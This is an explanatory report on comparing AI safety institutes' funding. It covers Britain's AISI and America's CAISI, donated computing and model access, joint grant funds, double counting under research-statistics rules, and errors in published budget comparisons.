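The government's cost also depends on the hours it reserves, whether or not AISI uses them. If AISI had a tenth of Isambard-AI to itself but used only half of that, the government would still be giving up a tenth of the machine, though AISI would benefit only from the hours it used. The unused hours matter in Britain because DSIT found that demand for public research computers routinely exceeded supply.

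Comparing values over several years is harder because computing is getting cheaper. The first £300 million bought 21 exaFLOPS, at about £14 million each. DSIT's planned expansion would add 399 for a little over £1 billion, or about £2.5 million each. An institute given the same value of computing in 2025 and 2030 could therefore do several times as much with it in 2030. Trackers should record the hours and chip type as well as the estimated value.

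### Public computing in other countries

In the United States, other agencies may pay for part of CAISI's testing. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments and let evaluators from other agencies take part (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). If another agency owns the secure computers, their cost is in that agency's accounts.

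The evaluators come through the TRAINS taskforce, which includes experts from the Energy Department. That department also owns national laboratories with some of the world's fastest supercomputers. CAISI could get computing time from them as well as expert help, but the taskforce's membership is not evidence that it does. Anyone tracking budgets would need a record of computing hours, or an agreement reserving them, before adding their value to CAISI's budget.

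The EU AI Office is in the same department as the European Commission's supercomputing branch, so its safety unit may be able to use European machines without paying for them. DSIT notes that British researchers can also use these machines because the UK belongs to EuroHPC, Europe's supercomputing partnership. AISI and the safety unit could therefore both use the same machine, and a tracker that added the machine's full cost to each one's total would count it twice.

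DSIT also lists Canada among the countries that have committed billions of dollars to public computing. A tracker should not count that whole sum as the Canadian institute's, just as it should not count the whole £1.5 billion as AISI's. The Canadian institute's access depends on whether Canada guarantees it a share, as Britain does for AISI. Japan's institute might borrow computing time from national research bodies, and its parent agency's accounts would not show the cost. For all these institutes, a tracker should mark free computing as unknown, not as zero.

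### What AI companies supply

Some of the most valuable contributions come from the companies whose models the institutes test. The AI Security Institute has access to leading models before release and to some information about how companies develop them. Edwards reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could see what a model could do when it did not refuse to help.

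Companies could also supply usage credits, which let testers run a model without paying the normal charge, and engineers, who might set up a test or explain a strange result. Neither AISI's description of its resources nor Edwards's report on the American agreements gives an amount for this help, so it is unclear how much of their model use the institutes pay for.

| Contribution | What AISI or CAISI has disclosed | What a valuation would still need |
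|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Both have it | Number of models and length of access |
| Models with weaker safeguards | Developers often supply them to CAISI | Which models, and for how long |
| Free use of models | No amount | Credits received and used |
| Company engineers' time | No amount | Hours worked for the institute |

The missing amounts could be large enough to affect comparisons. If CAISI used $10,000 to $100,000 of free model time in each of 40 evaluations, the total would be $400,000 to $4 million. Spread over two years, that is $200,000 to $2 million a year, or 2 to 18 percent of the center's $11 million base. These costs per evaluation are invented, but they illustrate why "free model access" is too vague to compare without a dollar value.

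#### Why list prices can mislead

Valuing free model use at the company's *list price*, which is what an ordinary customer would pay, may greatly overstate its value. Suppose a developer gives Norland's institute credits with a list price of 3 million crowns. Running the model costs the developer 1 million crowns. Without the credits, the institute would have run fewer tests and spent only 500,000 crowns on them.

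The donated computing is worth 3 million crowns at list price, but it costs the company 1 million and saves the institute 500,000. A tracker should use the 500,000 to measure how much cash the institute would otherwise have spent, and count tests to measure how much testing it can do. The 3 million is the least useful of these figures, particularly if large customers get discounts.

List prices can also understate what access to a model is worth. An unreleased model without safeguards has no list price, and an institute may be unable to buy access to it. Valuing that access at the released version's price would leave out much of what makes it useful.

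Companies also benefit from giving institutes access to their models, since an institute may find a dangerous weakness before the public does, so not all of this access should be counted as a donation. Access is also less secure than a budget because institutes generally depend on voluntary agreements for it. The most informative comparison would list the models each institute tested, when it got access and whether the safeguards were on, without converting the access into money.

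### Grants and joint funds

In March 2025 AISI opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for outside research on AI security. The fund offered up to £200,000 per project to researchers and non-profits worldwide, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. AISI aimed to announce the winners within 12 weeks, so most of the spending probably fell in 2025/26 or later. If the whole £5 million came out of AISI's original £66 million budget for 2025/26, about £61 million was left for everything else.

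AISI's larger programme, the Alignment Project, pays for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It started in July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported that the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, by the time AISI announced the first 60 grants.

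The Alignment Project lists other backers, including companies such as Microsoft and Anthropic, philanthropic organisations such as Schmidt Sciences, and the Canadian and Australian institutes. Two British public research funders, UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), also take part.

Adding the £27 million to AISI's £60 million budget would be a mistake. The £27 million is not a yearly amount, and AISI planned another round of applications after the first. Some of the money comes from companies and foreign governments. AISI's own contribution may already be part of the £60 million, in which case adding the two figures would count it twice.

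AISI's announcement does not give AISI's own share, but subtracting OpenAI's £5.6 million and Canada's roughly £0.5 million leaves a maximum of about £20.9 million. The other backers' contributions would reduce this further.

One of these contributions is an offer of up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. It is unclear from the launch announcement whether the credits were part of the £15 million or additional to it. If they are part of the £27 million, AISI's own share is at most £15.9 million. Either way, the credits go to researchers who win grants, so they don't reduce AISI's own computing bill. The researchers may use less than the maximum.

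The project's third kind of support is private investment in start-ups. Investors receive part of the company and hope to make a profit, so this money should not be counted in AISI's budget or in the value of its grants.

Joint funds can cause double counting within one country too. UKRI, ARIA and AISI have separate lines in DSIT's research budget. Anyone who counted the whole Alignment Project as AISI spending and then added up British public spending would count the money from UKRI and ARIA twice.

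Subtracting grants from a budget does not show exactly how much an institute has for testing, because running the grant programme takes staff time away from the institute's own research. AISI received more than 800 applications for the first round and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, and its research teams can also advise the winners.

### How Canada's contribution can be counted more than once

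The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), the charity that manages the Canadian institute's outside grants, is also the channel for Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project. The Canadian institute offered up to C$1 million through CIFAR to support Canadian research, according to Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*. This money could appear in four places:

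1. the Canadian institute's C$50 million budget
2. CIFAR's accounts
3. the £27 million total for the Alignment Project
4. the accounts of the Canadian university or other organisation that does the research

A tracker that adds the Canadian institute's budget to the British-led fund's total counts the C$1 million twice, once for each country. Adding the universities' spending would count it a third time.

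This is easy to miss because the Alignment Project lists the Canadian institute and CIFAR as separate backers, although Davidson describes a single contribution. CIFAR has other donors, so it could also have added its own money. In February 2026 it published an article headed "CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative". Anyone adding up announcements would need to find out whether this is the same C$1 million or a second contribution.

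The possible error of C$1 million is small compared with Canada's C$50 million total, but it is a tenth of the institute's average yearly budget. Australia's contribution could be counted twice in the same way.

### How research statistics avoid double counting

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international standard for research statistics, has rules for money that passes through several organisations. These rules separate who did the research from who paid for it.

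Research that an organisation does in-house is *intramural*, and research that it pays others to do is *extramural*. Eurostat's *R & D expenditure by source of funds* (2022) explains that statisticians can trace payments by asking the organisations that received the money or those that paid it. Eurostat's basic measure of total research spending is intramural spending, whoever supplied the funds.

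In Statistics Finland's *Extramural research and development*, research that one organisation buys from another is extramural for the buyer and intramural for the provider. Adding the two together would therefore count the same project twice. Under Statistics Poland's *Extramural expenditures on R&D*, an organisation should count only its own money as extramural spending and leave out funds that it received from someone else and passed on.

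These rules settle the Canadian case. Suppose the full C$1 million comes from the Canadian ministry's budget, passes through CIFAR and the Alignment Project, and pays for research at a Canadian university:

| Organisation | Research done in-house | Own money spent on others' research |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian ministry | C$0 | C$1m |
| CIFAR | C$0 | C$0 |
| AISI, which runs the Alignment Project | C$0 | C$0 |
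| Canadian university | C$1m | C$0 |

Each column adds up to C$1 million, so the money counts once as research and once as funding. AISI has zeros in both columns even though the money is in its fund. If a British university did the research instead, the C$1 million of in-house research would move to Britain, but Canada would still be the funder.

OpenAI's £5.6 million is similar, but the funder is a company, so no government should count it as its own spending. In an OECD example, a government research institute has a budget of 10 million, including 3 million from outside contracts, and only the other 7 million counts as government funding. If OpenAI's money passed through AISI's accounts and raised its budget from £60 million to £65.6 million, the government's contribution would still be £60 million. The OECD applies the same net approach to loans such as CAISI's.

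The manual cannot make all institute budgets comparable. The OECD designed its measure of government research budgets for whole governments, and it covers only research, so it would leave out much of an institute's policy work. Countries may also report authorizations, obligations or actual spending, as long as each country is consistent, so two governments could follow the rules and still publish figures from different stages of the budget.

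The OECD recommends counting the cost of building a supercomputer when the government pays for it, preferably on a separate line, because a large purchase can distort comparisons. Running costs, minus any user fees, count each year. Depreciation is left out because the construction cost has already been counted.

Under these rules, the £225 million for Isambard-AI is counted once, in Britain's research budget. Adding the value of AISI's hours on it, such as the £1.3 million to £4.4 million estimated for 1.4 million GPU-hours, would count part of the machine twice. A comparison of AISI with another institute should include the value of those hours and leave out the £225 million.

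## How did trackers and journalists reach their figures, and do the figures hold up?

Think tanks and journalists rarely track funding as closely as research statisticians do. Most take one published figure for each country, convert it to dollars and compare the results. This is quick, but any mistake about what a figure covers makes the comparison wrong, and other writers then copy the mistake. In 2026 a personal blog, veda.ng, was still repeating budget estimates from autumn 2024, though it told readers how old they were.

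### Three comparisons from autumn 2024

CFG, then called the International Center for Future Generations, published its comparison in about September 2024. It worked mainly from public documents, and also interviewed institute staff and outside researchers. It gave two conflicting accounts of Britain's funding. In the summary and main table, it reported that £100 million was "secured until 2030". Later, it described the £100 million as only an initial investment and reported that the government had also promised to keep AISI's yearly funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030.

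If the £100 million covered the six fiscal years from 2024/25 to 2029/30, AISI would have had £16.7 million a year. If it covered only the two years to March 2025, and funding then continued at £50 million a year, the total by 2030 would have been £350 million. The second reading fits the government's later plans much better, since they gave AISI £306 million for the five years from 2025/26, on top of the original sum. CFG probably left out the yearly funding when it shortened two facts to fit a table.

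Later that September, the Center for AI Policy used CFG's totals to argue that the US was underfunding its institute. It converted the totals to dollars and tried to find how many years each covered. CFG had given no period for the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, so the Center for AI Policy assumed five years. It concluded that even on a yearly basis, American funding was "middling at best".

The next table reconstructs that yearly comparison, using average 2025 exchange rates and assuming that the British money covered six years and the Singaporean money five.

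| Institute | Total in CFG's comparison | Years | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £100m ($132m) | 6 (assumed) | $22m |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m ($53m) | 5 (assumed) | $10.5m |
| US | $10m | 1 | $10m |
| Singapore | S$50m ($38.5m) | 5 (assumed) | $7.7m |
| Canada | C$50m ($36m) | 5 | $7.2m |

The US comes third of five, so "middling" described these numbers fairly, but the numbers are weak. Britain's average is far too low because it comes from the shortened version of CFG's finding. The other four are so close together that a small change reorders them. For example, Congress set the American $10 million limit for fiscal 2024 alone, but CFG labelled it "2024/25". A reader who took that to mean two fiscal years would halve the US average to $5 million and put the US last.

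The Center for AI Policy took the £100 million figure from CFG, so the fact that both publications give the same number is no evidence that it was right.

CSIS published its own comparison in October, based on public statements and private conversations with officials. It attributed its British figure of about £50 million a year to "CSIS sources". Readers can't check a figure from unnamed sources, but this one has held up better than the £16.7 million a year implied by CFG's summary, because AISI's first published budget, for 2025/26, was £66 million.

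CSIS concluded that the institutes had "strong similarities" in funding and staff, with yearly budgets of around $10 million. It listed three exceptions, two of which disappear on inspection:

- **Canada's C$50 million** looked large because CSIS found no period for it. CFG had already reported that it covered five years, which makes it about $7.2 million a year.
- **The American increase of $47.7 million** was a request for NIST's AI work in general, and Congress did not fund it.
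- **Britain's £50 million a year** was a real exception, at more than six times the typical budget.

#### How the same institutes looked both similar and different

CFG found "funding disparities" among largely the same institutes. It compared a multi-year British total with a one-year American sum, producing a 13-to-1 gap. CSIS compared yearly budgets and treated Britain as an outlier. With yearly figures for every country, both descriptions are partly right, because Britain was far ahead and the other institutes with known budgets were close together.

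The two organisations also compared budgets for different reasons. CFG wanted to know which institutes would have the most influence, so the gap between the largest and smallest budgets mattered to it. CSIS was writing before the institutes' first joint meeting and wanted to know whether they could work as partners, and a typical budget is more useful for that. Both had few figures to work with. CFG's report gives amounts for only five institutes, so a statement about "most" budgets could depend on three or four of them.

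The claim of similar staff sizes is harder to accept. CSIS wrote that the more established institutes had about 20 to 30 staff. That would be $330,000 to $500,000 per person at an institute with a $10 million budget, but £1.7 million to £2.5 million per person at AISI, which had about £50 million. Either AISI spent most of its money on things other than its own staff, such as computing and grants, or the count left out many of its employees.

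### British and American budgets in the press

Since 2024 most comparisons have been between AISI and CAISI. In 2026 four news outlets published figures that imply very different gaps:

| Outlet | British figure | American figure | British money as a multiple of American |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, May | £360m, no period | $10m "this year" | 48 |
| Mint, September | £240m, several years | $10m a year | 32 |
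| Mint, September | About £66m a year | $10m a year | 8.7 |
| Associated Press, November | Not given | $10m a year | About 8 |
| Transformer, July | Not given | About $15m this year | "Almost six" |

The New York Times and Mint did not calculate the multiples in their rows, but readers can get them by dividing one figure by the other. The two largest multiples are wrong as comparisons of yearly funding because the British sums cover several years.

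The New York Times did not explain what made up the £360 million. It could be the sum of the £240 million planned for 2026/27 to 2029/30, the £69 million budget for 2025/26 and about £50 million for 2024/25. That total would cover six years and average £60 million a year, about eight times the American $10 million. The article appeared five months before the government announced another £120 million in October 2026, so that money probably does not explain the figure, although adding it to the £240 million also gives exactly £360 million.

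The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's yearly budget. AISI's planned budget for 2026/27 is £60 million ($79 million), which gives almost exactly that ratio. The older figure of £66 million would have given a ratio closer to one-ninth, so the AP probably used the right British figure for the year.

### Does AISI have "almost six times" CAISI's funding?

Transformer used the $15 million figure that includes half of CAISI's loan, but did not give the British budget it compared with it. The most likely figure is the £66 million on AISI's website. That is $87 million, or 5.8 times $15 million, which matches Transformer's "almost six", but Transformer may have used a different budget or exchange rate.

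The ratio changes with the figures on either side:

| AISI's budget | CAISI at $10m | CAISI at $11m | CAISI at $15m | NIST's whole AI line, $56m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £60m, plan for 2026/27 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| £66m, first plan for 2025/26 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| £69m, raised plan for 2025/26 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 6.1 | 1.6 |

The best pairing is probably £60 million with $11 million, because both figures are single-year plans from the departments or agencies responsible for the institutes. The ratio is 7.2, or 7.7 using £64.5 million for AISI, which matches the American fiscal year 2026 more exactly. Transformer's "almost six" is somewhat low but of the right order of magnitude. It is low because including the loan reduced the ratio by more than using an older British figure raised it.

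It is reasonable to count the loan when estimating what CAISI had available, but the comparison should then count AISI's extra resources too. If AISI's free time on public supercomputers were worth £1.3 million to £15.0 million a year, as the earlier estimates suggest, AISI would have 5.9 to 7.1 times CAISI's $15 million.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published the same $15 million figure in 2026 and calculated it the same way, so the figure did not start with one journalist. The think tank acknowledged in a note that the loan was for a narrower purpose than CAISI's present work, and that Congress had provided "up to" $10 million. It had also signed the April letter, organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation, that put CAISI's money at $10 million. The two figures are compatible because the letter covered only what Congress had provided.

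The Institute for Progress described the administration's request for $27 million in fiscal 2027 as a step up from a "$15 million baseline", which would be an increase of 80 percent. NIST compared the same request with its $11 million base, which gives an increase of 145 percent. Only the $15 million includes loan money, so comparing it with the $27 million understates the proposed growth.

#### The claim about staff

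Transformer also wrote that AISI has "more than three times" CAISI's staff. The New York Times reported that AISI had roughly 100 employees, so the claim is correct if CAISI has 33 or fewer. The earlier estimates for CAISI, based on NIST's budget, ranged from 16 to 54.

A cost model from the Institute for Progress offers another way to estimate the number. The think tank assumed that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and support. It added 10 percent for other overheads, then a further 10 percent of the combined amount for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing:

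*cost per employee = $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 = about $454,000*

At that cost, $11 million would support 24 people and $15 million would support 33. AISI's 100 employees would be 4.2 or 3.0 times those numbers. AISI reports on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff alone, so its total may be higher, which would raise the ratios. Transformer's claim is therefore plausible, but the model was designed to estimate the cost of a larger CAISI, and the center may spend its present budget differently.

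### When an institute gets credit for other people's money

A much larger error comes from crediting an institute with its parent body's budget. Cummings (2026) wrote in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, an article on a grants-advice site, that CAISI had just received $55 million, its "largest funding allocation in history". The $55 million was the minimum that the congressional committees set for AI work across NIST, CAISI's parent body.

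The article's own figures show the mistake. Cummings divided the $55 million into $10 million for CAISI's operations and $45 million for NIST's broader AI research, and added that the $10 million matched the previous two years, so it can't be a record increase. Less than three weeks later, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in its letter that the $55 million was for NIST, including $10 million for CAISI, which is correct except that it omits the words "up to".

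Someone who relied on the $55 million figure would conclude that AISI's planned £60 million was only 1.4 times CAISI's budget, when it was actually about seven times.

The British announcement of October 2026 could lead to a similar mistake. AFP reported that the government promised an additional £120 million for AISI and, in the same package, £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which is to use AI to detect and track biological threats. Because AISI also works on biological risks, a tracker might add the two and credit AISI with £220 million. The lab's money should have its own row unless the government makes the lab part of AISI.

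### Adjusting for the size of a country

Several writers argue that comparing raw budgets is unfair to small countries or too favorable to large ones, so they divide each budget by another figure, usually national income, total government spending or private investment in AI.

#### National income and government spending

AISI's budget is about seven times CAISI's. The American economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's, so as a share of national income AISI's budget is more than fifty times as large. Canada's institute averages $7.2 million a year, and Singapore's averages $7.7 million if its grant lasts five years. Canada's economy is about four times the size of Singapore's, so Singapore appears to spend about four times as much as a share of national income.

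These ratios are useful for judging how much of its wealth a country devotes to the work, but much less useful for judging what an institute can do. Relative to the size of each country's economy, CAISI's budget is about a fiftieth of AISI's. But CAISI can buy about a seventh as much computing and staff time as AISI, since companies don't charge American customers more because the US economy is larger.

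The Institute for Progress compared shares of total government spending instead, and calculated that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on AISI. That figure is hard to reproduce. British public spending is roughly £1.3 trillion a year, or $1.7 trillion, and American federal spending is roughly $7 trillion. If AISI receives £66 million a year, an equal share of the US federal budget would be about $360 million.

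The choice of total for British public spending could explain much of the difference. Government departments' own budgets leave out most pensions, benefits and debt interest, and come to about half of all British public spending. Dividing by those budgets alone would roughly double the American equivalent, to about $700 million. But American federal spending includes pensions and debt interest, so the two totals would no longer cover the same things.

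Even a careful comparison of shares of government spending has a problem, because the two totals cover different services. British public spending includes schools, police and local services, much of which American states and cities pay for outside the federal budget. The same share of each total therefore doesn't reflect the same level of commitment.

The think tank reached its main estimate by costing the tasks that the administration had given CAISI, without relying on the $850 million. The total was $84 million a year, close to AISI's $79 million to $87 million. The think tank also costed a smaller version at $26 million, which would run basic evaluations but leave many of the other tasks undone. Critics can challenge an estimate built from tasks item by item, which they can't do with one based on a share of government spending. They could ask, for instance, whether CAISI needs to develop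 its own tests for biological weapons if another agency has them.

#### Private investment in AI

The Center for AI Policy compared safety funding with each country's private AI investment, using figures from Stanford University's AI Index. This measure has some merit, since a government has more influence over developers based in its own country. But private investment can change much faster than a public budget. If investment in Norland's AI companies rose from 2 billion to 4 billion crowns in a year while its institute kept spending 9 million, the ratio would fall from 0.45 percent to 0.23 percent, and Norland would appear to have halved its commitment to safety.

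National investment is also a poor match for what the institutes test. AISI's researchers have examined models from three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to The New York Times. Dividing AISI's budget by British investment therefore leaves out the industry behind much of what it tests. Dividing by worldwide investment instead would rank the institutes exactly as their raw budgets do, because every budget would have the same denominator.

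Some comparisons only make a number memorable. The Center for AI Policy noted that the football commentator Tom Brady earned nearly four times the American institute's budget in a year, and the Institute for Progress compared its $84 million with the price of one F-35 fighter. Both comparisons make the sums look small for a government, but neither shows how much money testing AI requires.

### When a rough ranking is good enough

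Most readers don't need an exact ratio between two institutes' budgets, so the existing rankings can be useful even if the figures behind them are imprecise. If one institute has many times another's budget, mistakes about exchange rates, fiscal years and overheads won't change their order. The order holds if the lowest plausible figure for the institute that seems richer is still above the highest plausible figure for the one that seems poorer.

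If AISI underspent its £60 million by 17 percent, as the Advanced Research and Invention Agency did in 2025/26, and passed £10 million to outside researchers, about £40 million, or $53 million, would remain. That is still 3.5 times the $15 million figure for CAISI that includes the loan. The claim that AISI is better funded than CAISI therefore holds up, even though "almost six times" and "one-eighth" are not exact.

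The order would also stay the same if Congress granted the administration's $27 million request and AISI's budget remained at £60 million. It would change if Congress approved the $100 million a year that Congressman Obernolte has proposed, unless Britain's additional £120 million arrived quickly enough to keep AISI ahead.

The figures are not precise enough to rank institutes with similar budgets. The EU's AI safety unit costs between €3 million and €13 million a year, or about $3 million to $15 million, and CAISI has between $10 million and $15 million. Either budget could be larger, so any ranking of the two is a guess. Small changes over time are just as uncertain. AISI's planned budget fell by 9 percent between 2025/26 and 2026/27, and a tracker that was wrong by 20 percent in either year could report a rise.

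Two errors in opposite directions can also hide a large gap. Someone who relied on CFG's summary would credit AISI with £100 million over six years, or $22 million a year, while someone who relied on Cummings would credit CAISI with $55 million. A tracker that combined these figures would report that the American institute had two and a half times as much money as the British one, and it could cite a published source for each figure.

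In September 2026 a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that Britain had the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Mint also called AISI the world's best-funded agency of its kind. AISI is well ahead of the other institutes whose budgets are public, but ranking it first in the world requires figures for the rest. The New York Times lists China among the countries with similar institutes, and neither CFG nor CSIS included a Chinese institute in its comparison. The New York Times's description of AISI as "one of the world's largest and best-funded" is easier to defend.

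The best-funded institute is not necessarily the "best-resourced", because an institute also needs models to test. The Financial Times had reported that Anthropic withheld its latest model from AISI, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the prime minister about the report in Parliament, according to LBC. If the report was right, a larger budget would not have given AISI access to that model.
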